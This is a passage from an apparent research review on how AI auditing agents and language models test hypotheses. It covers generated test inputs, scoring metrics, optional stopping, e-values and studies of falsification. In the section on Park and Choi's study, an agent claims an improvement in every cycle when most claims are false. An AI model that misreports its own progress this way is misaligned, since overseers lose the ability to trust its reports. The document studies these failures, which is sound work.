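This defence of positive testing assumes that the tests are typical of the cases they represent. The astronomer points a telescope at stars that already exist, and some of the 100 will have no planets, whatever the hypothesis. An auditor's test generator, by contrast, creates its cases. In the bench example, half of the non-wooden benches in the reference images refute the hypothesis, but only 5% of the generated ones do. Klayman and Ha's formulas relate *A* to *B*, and they apply to *a* and *b* only if the generator's pictures resemble the reference images.

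### How strong is the argument?

Tests written from a hypothesis may fail to refute it because the test generator receives the hypothesis but not the truth. The generator has to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves open, and it tends to make the same choices each time. A false hypothesis makes a wrong prediction only on inputs where something it omits or misdescribes affects the score. If the generator's usual choices make such inputs rare, the false hypothesis will pass, and it will pass again when researchers grade it on inputs made in the same way.

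The description of the generator is accurate for SAIA's check. If the hypothesis suggests several possible biases, the prompt writer is also instructed to cover them all and to test only one in each picture. These precautions are sensible, but only for causes named in the hypothesis.

"Habitual" is a little unfair, since the writer also has to vary the pictures. Varying them should work quite well when the missing cause is something most people would think to change, such as the background, but much less well when it is a detail that the image generator adds by itself. The claim about where a false hypothesis goes wrong is nearly a matter of logic, at least for a classifier that always gives the same picture the same score.

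The remaining claim, that refuting inputs are rare, is empirical and will be true of some hypotheses and false of others. For example, if a detector needs both wood and a beach, a generator would have to put nearly all its wooden benches on beaches to hide the error. The argument therefore establishes that a false hypothesis can get a very high score, but not how many high-scoring hypotheses are false.

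Half of SAIA's test pictures are negative tests, but Klayman and Ha's analysis explains why this isn't enough to avoid the mistake Wason's participants made. They distinguish two meanings of looking for disconfirmation: testing cases that the hypothesis predicts will lack the property, and testing cases that are likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. SAIA's ten prompts that are meant to score low do the first. They also do the second for attributes in the hypothesis, because Li and colleagues include negative examples with only some of those attributes. If the hypothesis were "wooden benches on beaches" and the detector accepted either attribute, a metal bench on a beach would be an obvious negative example, and it would score high. But when the hypothesis is just "wooden benches", a beach is no longer an obvious thing to include.

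Wrong hypotheses do fail this check in practice. Most SAIA runs need more than one round, so the first conclusion usually doesn't survive. In one run, SAIA concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. But in the test pictures, the detector scored highest when a child was playing with the bear, whatever the setting, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. This is good evidence that the test can reject some wrong hypotheses.

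However, the hypothesis about teddy bears failed because the image generator had separated classrooms from children at play. The check would miss errors that the generator can't separate from the truth. Suppose SAIA proposes 100 false hypotheses, and the check exposes 80 while the other 20 resemble the classroom example. The check would have a respectable record of catching errors, but those 20 would all get excellent grades. On a real model, we can observe which hypotheses fail, but we need some other source of evidence to count the false ones that pass.

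Generated pictures do have one advantage over photographs, which is that they can separate features that usually occur together. If most wooden benches are in parks, a collection of photographs may be no better than SAIA's pictures at separating wood from parks, but a generator can draw a wooden bench in a hospital corridor. A test that changes only the material, as a controlled experiment would, is stronger evidence about the material's effect than any number of photographs in which wood and parks occur together.

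It is hard to change only the material in a picture. If the generator also changes the setting, we can't tell from the scores which change mattered. Editing a picture is safer than generating a new one, and SAIA can edit pictures during its free experiments. When the image generator ignores a prompt, SAIA usually edits one of the real photographs or leaves the faulty pictures out of its analysis. But the check that ends a run compares two groups of newly generated pictures rather than pairs that differ in one respect.

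Li and colleagues tested how well SAIA copes with a bad image generator. In one experiment, they replaced half of the image prompts with empty ones, and SAIA detected the problem and adapted in 80% of these trials. In another, they gave it a tie detector that relies on men and changed "a person" in the image prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the right answer at every proportion, though it needed more rounds when the pictures were mostly of men. These results are encouraging, but unrelated pictures are easy to spot, and SAIA's instructions specifically suggest checking for gender, while nothing would prompt it to check for blackboards.

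### Would a different metric help?

Some scoring formulas are worse than others at detecting a hypothesis that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks to identify them. Both start with a neuron, its correct concept, and labels marking which inputs contain that concept. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of positive labels by adding new ones at random, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. The inputs and the neuron's activations stay the same, so a good formula should score the altered labels lower than the original ones.

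They tried 18 metrics on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. Only five did:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, a close relative of correlation
- the F1-score, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that occur) with recall (the share of actual activations that the explanation predicts)
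- intersection over union, or IoU, which divides the number of correctly predicted activations by the number that were predicted, actual or both
- AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over a range of cut-offs

Both of SAIA's measures failed the test with missing labels. When half the labels were missing, the balanced score, which Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse balanced accuracy, fell for only 64% of the real neurons. The difference between group averages, which SAIA uses to decide when to stop, fell for 60%. Both measures did well when there were extra labels, so their weakness is in detecting explanations that are too narrow, like "wooden" for a detector that also accepts beaches. Recall has the opposite weakness, and plain accuracy failed both tests.

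The failures occur mostly with rare concepts. Suppose that 10 inputs out of 10,000 contain the concept and activate the neuron. Deleting half of the concept's labels leaves five predictions of high activation, all correct, and 9,995 predictions of low activation, five of them wrong. The balanced score falls only from 1 to 0.99975, although the explanation now misses half of the inputs that activate the neuron. The F1-score falls from 1 to 0.67.

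Switching to the F1-score wouldn't solve this problem in SAIA's tests. The concept isn't rare in them, since half the pictures are supposed to contain it. Pictures that would refute the hypothesis are rare, and a better formula can't make up for pictures that nobody generated. The table gives the scores of the "wooden" hypothesis in the bench example, first on the generated test with 5% of non-wooden benches on a beach, then on the reference images.

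| Metric | Generated test | Reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced score | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| F1-score | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| IoU | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Three metrics that pass the sanity checks do little better than the balanced score on the generated test. In the classroom example, all four would give perfect scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues recognise that generated inputs also cause problems. Evaluators usually label an input by the prompt that produced it and assume all other inputs lack the concept, even though some contain it. One of the paper's suggestions is to have a separate model label every input by its content. Another is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combine the two in an F1-score.

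The combined method would work well in the bench example. Precision on the generated pictures is 1 and recall on the reference images is 0.67, so the F1-score is 0.80, the same as on the reference images alone. The method would help less with the classrooms. Recall on the photographs is 0.875, because some teachers with blackboards are not in classrooms, but precision is still 1 on the generated pictures and only 0.7 on the photographs. The combined F1-score would be 0.93 instead of 0.78, because its precision still comes from a generator that never draws a classroom without a blackboard.

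## Whether language models look for evidence against their own hypotheses

An audit can miss what drives a subject model because of its protocol or because of the agent's habits. If the image generator puts a blackboard in every classroom, for example, even an agent that tries hard to refute its classroom hypothesis may fail. If the agent only asks for teachers in classrooms, the problem is its habits, and a perfect image generator would not fix it.

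SAIA's protocol partly makes up for such a habit, since half the pictures in the final check are negative tests. But the agent chooses what to test during its free experiments, and MAIA consists only of such experiments. Researchers have studied what language models do with that freedom by having them play games in which the player must find a rule. The player can try any input and nearly always gets a correct answer, so if a model fails to find the rule, the test generator isn't the cause.

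### Wason's task for language models

Wason's 2-4-6 experiment had 29 participants, who could test triples and announce a rule whenever they liked. Six announced the correct rule on their first attempt, and 21 eventually did. The six had made an average of 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, compared with 0.24 for the others.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task for language models. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. Over 45 rounds, it alternates between guessing the rule and testing a new triple. It learns whether each triple fits but never whether a guess is right. Each starting triple fits several rules. For example, −1, −81, −91 is descending, all negative, and made up of numbers ending in 1.

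To count positive tests, the researchers had a language model turn each guess into a short Python program, then ran the program on the next triple. The test was positive if the triple satisfied the program. One of the researchers checked 200 of these labels by hand and agreed with 197.

The experiments covered eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of eleven settings. In every setting the model ran more positive tests than negative ones, with 0.14 to 0.72 negative tests for each positive test. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, where a game counted as a success if any of the model's guesses was right.

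Reasoning improved the results but didn't make the models more inclined to try to disprove their guesses. Qwen3-32B, an open model, found the rule in 33% of games without reasoning and 41% with it, but its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the player is told to pick a feature of the example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. In Dual-Goal, triples that fit the rule are called "DAX" and all others "MED", and the player has to find both rules, so a triple that doesn't fit the DAX rule gives useful information about the MED rule. The table shows average success rates.

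| Settings | Ordinary prompt | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 13% | 25% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, averages the effects of the two prompts in the settings with reasoning. Across all eleven settings, the improvement is from 32% to 39%.

Only the prompt changed, so the improvement can be credited to the prompts. It is less clear that they worked by increasing the number of negative tests. In a shorter game, where the models received a list of candidate rules, Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model's success rate stayed at 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version was too easy for the strategy to matter much. Another possible reason, based on Klayman and Ha's analysis, is that some wrong guesses are too broad and need a positive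 test to expose them.

The researchers also recorded the tests a model ran with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then fine-tuned the model to run the same tests without the prompt. Qwen3-32B's success on new rules rose from 41% to 64%.

The Blicket task, from developmental psychology, was used to test whether the habit would transfer. A few of the objects in a room are "blickets", and whether a machine turns on depends on which objects the player puts on it. The rule might require any one blicket, for example, or all of them. The player has to identify both the blickets and the rule. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these games, compared with 57% for the original model. The original model solved 86% when given a Think-in-Opposites prompt.

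After the same training, the smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 32% to 34% on the Blicket task. Another version of Qwen3-8B, trained on the larger model's tests, improved from 21% to 59% on Wason's task. It solved only 38% of the Blicket games, a gain that could be due to chance. The evidence for transfer to the Blicket task therefore comes from one model.

### When the first guess is too narrow

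Bertolazzi and colleagues designed FALSIFYBENCH so that a player's first guess will usually be too narrow and only a negative test can refute it. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal" or "artifact", and the three starting items come from a narrower category inside it. A player who sees a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid will probably think of electrical parts. Any other electrical parts it tries will also fit, because they are all artifacts. In each of its 20 turns, the player can either test three more items or guess the rule.

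Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B, which reason at length before answering, won 75% and 68%. Among instruction-tuned models, which answer without this reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12% and 21%, less than any instruction-tuned model.

Positive tests made up 27% of the tests GPT-5.2-Chat ran and between 66% and 82% of those run by instruction-tuned models. Across the twelve models, those that relied more on positive tests tended to win fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that negative testing is the main reason models succeed.

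That is partly by design, since the starting items were chosen to make positive tests uninformative. The pattern also holds within individual models, so it isn't just that better models make more negative tests. For GPT-5.2-Chat, positive tests were 20% of all tests in games it won and 50% in games it lost. However, a player that has run out of good ideas might make more positive tests because it is losing.

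Negative tests also don't help much if the player misreads the results. In one game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, nine of its 14 tests were negative. The rule was "artifact", and the results had shown that a gear, a spring and a pulley fitted it, while happiness, freedom and velocity did not. After "chair, car, computer" also fitted, the model guessed that the rule was words containing the letter "o", although "chair" and "car" have no "o".

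### Evidence that models collect but don't use

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, studied this kind of failure in a task closer to auditing. They gave seven language models simulated organisms with 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. A model could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effect on three traits. It then had to name the fault and, without learning whether that diagnosis was right, propose a treatment.

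The researchers knew how each organism worked, so they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from others that caused the same symptoms. Only 24.1% of the models' experiments did this, hardly more than the 19.2% expected from choosing at random. The models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

In one session, a model suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008. The model ran 14 more experiments and still named G008, but its treatment worked. Cures despite a wrong diagnosis were common. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 11. A treatment can work by compensating for a fault elsewhere in the network, much as a false hypothesis about a classifier can get a high predictiveness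 score.

To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete records of earlier experiments and had them choose between two possible faults. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the record also included what each fault predicted, but 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. SAIA's final check supplies predictions for only one hypothesis, so the agent still has to work out what a rival hypothesis would have predicted.

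Other research agents show similar problems. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that, across more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, agents ignored evidence in 68% and changed their minds after a refutation in 26%. The 26% is hard to interpret by itself, since an agent that was right from the start had nothing to change. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) describes 50 failed attempts by a language model to complete game levels. The model proposed a rule in all of them, and in 32 it carried on despite contrary evidence in its context.

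### Deciding when to guess

An auditor that stops when it is confident needs to judge well how confident it should be. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't measure this, because their models had to guess in every round and play all 45 rounds.

FALSIFYBENCH lets the player choose when to guess. A wrong guess uses up only one turn and gets the reply "Incorrect", so the player can also guess to gather information. Llama-4-Maverick averaged 6.9 guesses per game. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.9, so in some games it never guessed. In the games they won, most models took 8 to 11 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat took 5.6. Some of the stronger models lost games in which they had reached the right rule, because they moved on to another rule or ran out of turns before guessing it.

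A benchmark from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, penalizes wrong guesses more heavily. It uses Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule about which cards are allowed. On each turn the model plays a card, states its best guess and its confidence, and decides whether to commit to that guess. It loses one point for each turn it delays and two for each wrong guess it commits to, so it should commit once it is at least two-thirds sure.

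The 15 models included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 Pro. When models stated 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. This figure may exaggerate the problem because it includes every turn, so a model that keeps the same wrong rule for ten turns is counted as wrong ten times. But most models were willing to commit at a stated confidence of 80%, and most made more wrong guesses than the scoring system justified.

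GPT 5.2 Pro was much more cautious. It made only 0.13 wrong guesses per round, and it waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule before committing to it. It lost points by waiting and scored about 15, compared with 17.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. In an audit, its caution would probably be worthwhile, because another round of SAIA costs about 30 cents, whereas a false conclusion may never be discovered.

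### How far the games resemble an audit

The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, so their success rates may be out of date. The games also differ from an audit in ways that would matter even with newer models.

An auditor, unlike a model playing FALSIFYBENCH, isn't told when its conclusion is wrong. In one game, the hidden rule was "body part", and GPT-5.2-Chat guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors" after three tests. After learning that this was incorrect, it tested a heart, a kidney and a lung, which all fitted the rule, and it won the game. An auditor would have reported its first guess and stopped. FALSIFYBENCH's success rates therefore overstate how often a model's first conclusion is right. A model that relies on repeated guessing, as Llama-4-Maverick does, would lose its main source of correction as an auditor.

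An auditor's evidence is also noisier than the evidence in Wason's task, where one triple that breaks the guessed rule but fits the hidden one refutes the guess. In an audit, a low score for a wooden bench may only mean that the image generator drew it badly. Gogleva and colleagues showed models results where two faults predicted readings that differed by less than the measurement error. The models recognised such results as uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually picked the fault whose prediction was closer to the result. An auditor with this habit could drop a true hypothesis or keep a false one because of a meaningless difference in scores.

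Finding a counterexample is harder in an audit as well. With eight objects, the Blicket machine has only 256 possible combinations to test, and in the number task a model can write down any triple. The pictures in an audit can differ in countless ways, and the agent has to think of the difference that would produce a counterexample.

Think-in-Opposites may help somewhat here, because in the number game it starts from a feature of the example that need not be part of the player's hypothesis. An agent looking at a picture of a teacher might notice the blackboard and ask for a classroom without one, even if its hypothesis was only about classrooms. But it would still have to pick out the blackboard from everything else in the picture.

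Researchers can also require the agent to search for counterexamples instead of relying on it to do so unprompted. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should look for ways a scientific claim could fail, and that people should judge the claim by that standard. Popper, a method compared in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), runs experiments designed to refute the agent's hypothesis before the agent can submit it. The paper's own method has the agent check its hypothesis against all its earlier observations and competing hypotheses.

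An auditor could also design tests to separate competing hypotheses. For example, a test with wooden benches indoors could separate the hypothesis "wood" from the hypothesis "parks". This would address the weakness that Gogleva and colleagues found, because the auditor would have to state what each hypothesis predicts before seeing the result. But these tests could only separate hypotheses that somebody had thought of.

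## Stopping on a score and then reporting it

A false hypothesis can also pass by luck, even when the test inputs are fair. Scores on small tests are noisy, and an auditor that keeps testing until it sees a good score is likely to stop when noise has raised the score. If it then reports that score, it makes the hypothesis look better than it is. Statisticians use the term *optional stopping* for deciding when to stop collecting evidence by looking at the evidence so far.

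### Ten attempts at a 20-case test

Suppose an auditor checks its hypotheses on photographs collected for another purpose. In each round it draws 20 new ones, ten that the hypothesis predicts will score high and ten that it predicts will score low, and it stops if at least 15 predictions are right. If the hypothesis is worthless, each prediction is as likely to be right as a coin toss is to land heads. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 21,700 contain at least 15 heads, so a worthless hypothesis has a 2.1% chance of passing in any one round.

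That test is strict for an auditor that takes it once, but an auditor that takes it ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%, of passing at least once.

| Rounds | Chance that a worthless hypothesis passes at least once | Average of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.77 |

SAIA reports the first conclusion that passes its check, or the best of ten if none passes. With the 20-photograph test, an auditor following that rule would also report an average score of 0.67 for worthless hypotheses. The average is the same whether the auditor changes its hypothesis between rounds or retests the same one, because each round uses new photographs and its score varies independently by chance.

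Good hypotheses also benefit from luck, but less. A hypothesis that is right 75% of the time has a 62% chance of passing in any round, and when it passes, its average score is 0.81.

The 19% applies to an auditor whose hypotheses are all worthless. A real auditor learns from its failures, so its later hypotheses should be better than its early ones. It can also use a larger test. With 200 photographs per round instead of 20, the best score among ten worthless hypotheses averages only about 0.55.

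### What a fresh draw repairs

Researchers can remove this bias by testing the chosen hypothesis on new inputs that were not used to choose it. A worthless hypothesis then scores 0.5 on average, whatever it scored before. A new score on 20 photographs will still be noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Taking a fresh sample doesn't help with a self-confirming test distribution. If an image generator rarely produces the cases that would refute a hypothesis, they will be rare in the new sample too. The table compares two hypotheses tested on photographs with the earlier bench hypothesis, which the auditor tested on generated pictures.

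| Hypothesis | Average score when the search ends | Average score on a fresh draw from the same source | Accuracy on the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless, best of ten rounds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right 75% of the time, stopped on a pass | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Wooden benches", generated pictures | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.75 |

If a score falls sharply on a fresh draw, the original score was probably due partly to luck. If it stays high, luck is an unlikely explanation, but the hypothesis may still be false. Someone who sees only the first two rows could easily conclude that new test inputs are enough to make a grade trustworthy.

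SAIA's final grade seems to have come from a fresh draw, but luck may have raised the score of a rival method that ran ten agents and kept the conclusion with the highest predictiveness score. If Li and colleagues reported that same score without a fresh draw, the rival's result was too high, and SAIA still beat it.

A fresh draw also stops being fresh if researchers dislike the result and have the auditor try again, because the new test is then part of the stopping rule.

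An agent can use its own tests to decide when to stop without distorting its grade, provided it is graded on something else. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that test their own fixes, and scored the fixes with tests the agents never saw. In one set of new runs, stopping once the same fix had passed the agent's own tests twice cut the cost by 23%. The success rate fell by 1.0 percentage point, though a loss of two points was also consistent with the data. Yang and colleagues had designed the rule on earlier runs, which was sensible because picking the stopping rule that does best on the evaluation runs is another way of selecting on noise.

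### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have made the same mistake with brain scans. A scan measures activity in around 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, so researchers often pick out the voxels that respond to whatever they are studying and analyse only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed that using the same data to choose the voxels and to analyse them, which they called "double dipping", can produce findings from pure noise.

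In their main example, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the scanning runs to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the object's category and the task from brain activity with more than 90% accuracy. But the classifier did equally well when they repeated the analysis on random numbers.

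The researchers had used both the training and test runs to choose voxels, so the runs only looked separate. When they chose voxels with independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, which showed that the original finding was false. Accuracy for the object's category fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that finding had been exaggerated but was not false.

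Strict statistics at the selection stage didn't prevent the problem. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B. They located it with a properly corrected test that compared A with condition D, which favoured voxels where noise had raised the response to A. When they then compared A with B in the same data, they found a significant but false difference in 20 of 100 simulations. A correct test would give about five.

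Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. The researchers did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to the conclusion.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a simpler example, in which researchers divide neurons into groups by their activity before a treatment and then look for changes after it. The lowest readings will tend to rise even if the treatment does nothing, because some of them were low by chance.

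New data would correct all these errors, because no hypothesis determines what the scanner records. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a form of circularity that new data would not correct, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a discovery because they haven't tested their idea against what is already known. A new scan would also contain the known pattern, so the supposed discovery would replicate. Rubinov estimates that this form of circularity has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade.

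### Bets that allow early stopping

A fresh draw requires extra test cases, and auditors often have few to spare. They may also want to stop as soon as the evidence is clear, which ordinary significance tests don't allow. These tests use a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is nothing to find. By convention, researchers want it below 0.05. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that checking repeatedly and stopping when the p-value dips below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate well above 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that with unlimited data, this practice is certain to produce a false alarm.

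An *e-value* avoids this problem. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines it as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is that there is nothing to find, which here means that the auditor's hypothesis is worthless.

An e-value can be thought of as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1. Before each photograph, the gambler bets half of their current money at even odds that the auditor's prediction is right. A correct prediction multiplies the money by 1.5, and a wrong one by 0.5. If the hypothesis is worthless, the two outcomes are equally likely and the multipliers average 1, so the game is fair. If the hypothesis is right 75% of the time, the money tends to grow.

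| Predictions so far | E-value |
|---|---|
| 7 right, 0 wrong | 17.1 |
| 8 right, 0 wrong | 25.6 |
| 10 right, 1 wrong | 28.8 |
| 15 right, 5 wrong | 13.7 |
| 16 right, 4 wrong | 41.1 |

By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the e-value after every photograph and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that choosing when to stop playing doesn't make a fair game profitable. The gambler has to choose each stake before seeing the result, according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026). It should also never stake everything, because one loss would leave it with nothing for good.

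A test that allows early stopping requires stronger evidence to pass. Fifteen correct predictions out of 20 have a p-value of 0.021, which would pass an ordinary test, but their e-value is only 13.7, and passing takes 16 correct predictions. Inverting the p-value gives 48, which overstates the evidence because, as Ramdas and Wang explain, it is what a gambler would have won by choosing the best bet in hindsight. They call this "double dipping" too.

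An auditor that tries ten hypotheses needs a further correction. If it starts a new game with $1 for each, the chance that at least one worthless hypothesis reaches $20 could be around 40%. It can bring the overall risk back to 5% by requiring $200, which takes 18 correct predictions out of 20. Or it can carry its money over from one hypothesis to the next. Reaching $20 is then evidence that at least one hypothesis has some value, but it doesn't show which one.

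The game can be fair and still use the wrong pictures. Suppose an auditor uses the generated pictures from the bench example to bet that "wooden benches" is right more than 90% of the time. It would typically reach an e-value of 20 after about 70 pictures. Its conclusion would be true of the generator's pictures, but the hypothesis is right for only 75% of the reference images.

### Adaptive auditing

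Zhou and colleagues use bets of this kind to search for weaknesses in AI systems. They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a chosen threshold. At each step, the auditor picks a suspected failure mode, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the system will answer incorrectly.

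For example, suppose the threshold is 85% correct and the auditor bets as if the true figure were 60%. A wrong answer multiplies its money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If every group meets the threshold, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however it chooses the groups and whenever it stops. Because the auditor carries its money from group to group, reaching $20 shows that a failure mode exists, but not necessarily in which group.

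An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a test of the opposite claim, that this auditor will find a failure mode within a set budget of cases and keep sampling from failure modes after that. Rejecting the claim means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject the claim before the budget runs out, because an auditor that has found nothing so far could still find a failure mode with its next case.

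A weak auditor makes the audit easy to pass. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answered graduate-level science questions and did badly on chemistry. Auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed it, while an auditor with advance information about where the failures were could detect them with as few as 15 to 25 cases. They also audited a real tool that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The tool's agreement with human annotators ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and an auditor that learned from earlier results gradually focused on the weakest categories.

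The guarantee assumes that the auditor chooses only the group, and that cases within the group are drawn at random from the population the system will face. Zhou and colleagues recognise that an auditor sometimes has to write its own cases, and say that an honest description of the audit should then refer to what the generator produces. A failure mode found this way may be rarer in reality than the 5% minimum. If the auditor finds none, the system may still fail on inputs that the generator seldom produces.

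### POPPER's sequential tests

POPPER, the method that tries to refute an agent's hypothesis before the agent can submit it, also uses e-values. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, designed it for broad claims, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", that nobody can test directly. One agent works out something measurable that should follow from the claim and designs a test of it. A language model checks that the test is relevant, and another agent runs the analysis and returns a p-value, *p*. POPPER converts this into an e-value with the formula

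κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the claim once the product reaches a threshold, which was 10 in the experiments, for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

The ZAP70 example fits κ = 1/2. A test of protein interactions gave a p-value of 1, which reduced the e-value from 1 to 0.5. A test of whether ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of related genes gave 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The next test produced no result, and a test of rare mutations then gave 0.00047, which took the total to 30.78. (This total implies that the failed test counted as a p-value of 1 and halved the e-value.)

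The error guarantee depends on three assumptions. The tests must be relevant, meaning that if the gene has no effect on interleukin-2, there should be no real effect for any of them to detect. The agent must choose each test without seeing the data that test will use. The decision to stop must depend only on the evidence so far.

Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained, then counted how often POPPER still accepted a claim. On claims about interleukin-2, it did so 8% of the time with the relevance check and 34% without it. With a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was 78% even with the check. E-values can't protect against an agent that runs irrelevant tests or analyses them incorrectly.

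POPPER shows the design agent the names of a dataset's rows and columns but none of the values, to keep the choice of tests separate from the results. This may not be enough for public datasets, because the language model could have been trained on text about the findings. The experiment with shuffled data can't detect that problem, since shuffling destroys the relationships that the text might have described.

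POPPER's experiments used datasets that existed before the claim, so the claim could affect which data the agent analysed but not what the data contained. This makes POPPER a better model for an auditor than a check on newly generated pictures. But POPPER only rejects the possibility of no relationship, which is weak evidence for a hypothesis about what drives a classifier. If a classifier responds to blackboards, its scores will also be related to classrooms in real photographs. POPPER could correctly confirm that relationship, and the auditor could still wrongly conclude that classrooms drive the scores.

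### Agents that judge their own progress

An agent that decides when to stop from its own opinion doesn't have even a noisy score. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups. The agent proposed one change in each of six cycles, and a gate decided whether to keep the change. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up, based on features such as the number of steps and the length of the text.

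Park and Choi compared three gates. The first accepted whatever the agent described as an improvement. The second was a stronger language model that read the files and the changes but not the simulator's results. The third accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each gate had three runs, for a total of 54 cycles.

| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Highest average sign-ups | Final average sign-ups |
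|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger language model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of those claims were wrong according to the simulator. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer testimonials and similar features, claiming each time that they would help, and sign-ups fell to 91. The stronger model was more selective, but it also rejected 38% of the real improvements. The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used only one agent model and three runs per gate.

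The simulator used the same random numbers throughout each run, so chance could not make a harmful change look helpful. The stronger model made these errors because it couldn't see what affected sign-ups. On another task, where success meant meeting five requirements that it could check in the files, it accepted no useless changes.

The simulator gate accepts a change only when the simulated number rises, and the study counts an acceptance as wrong only when that same number fails to rise. The gate's 0% error rate is therefore guaranteed and, as Park and Choi say, is not a finding. A gate that accepted changes by coin toss would also have no errors if graded on the same toss, but a new toss would disagree with about half of its acceptances.

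Rerunning the simulator would give the same answer, so it would not expose an error in this study. It also couldn't show whether sign-ups were the right measure. In one cycle, the agent removed the email verification step, and simulated sign-ups rose by seven. The stronger model rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts, and the study counted that rejection as a mistake.

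## When the auditor and the grader make the same mistakes

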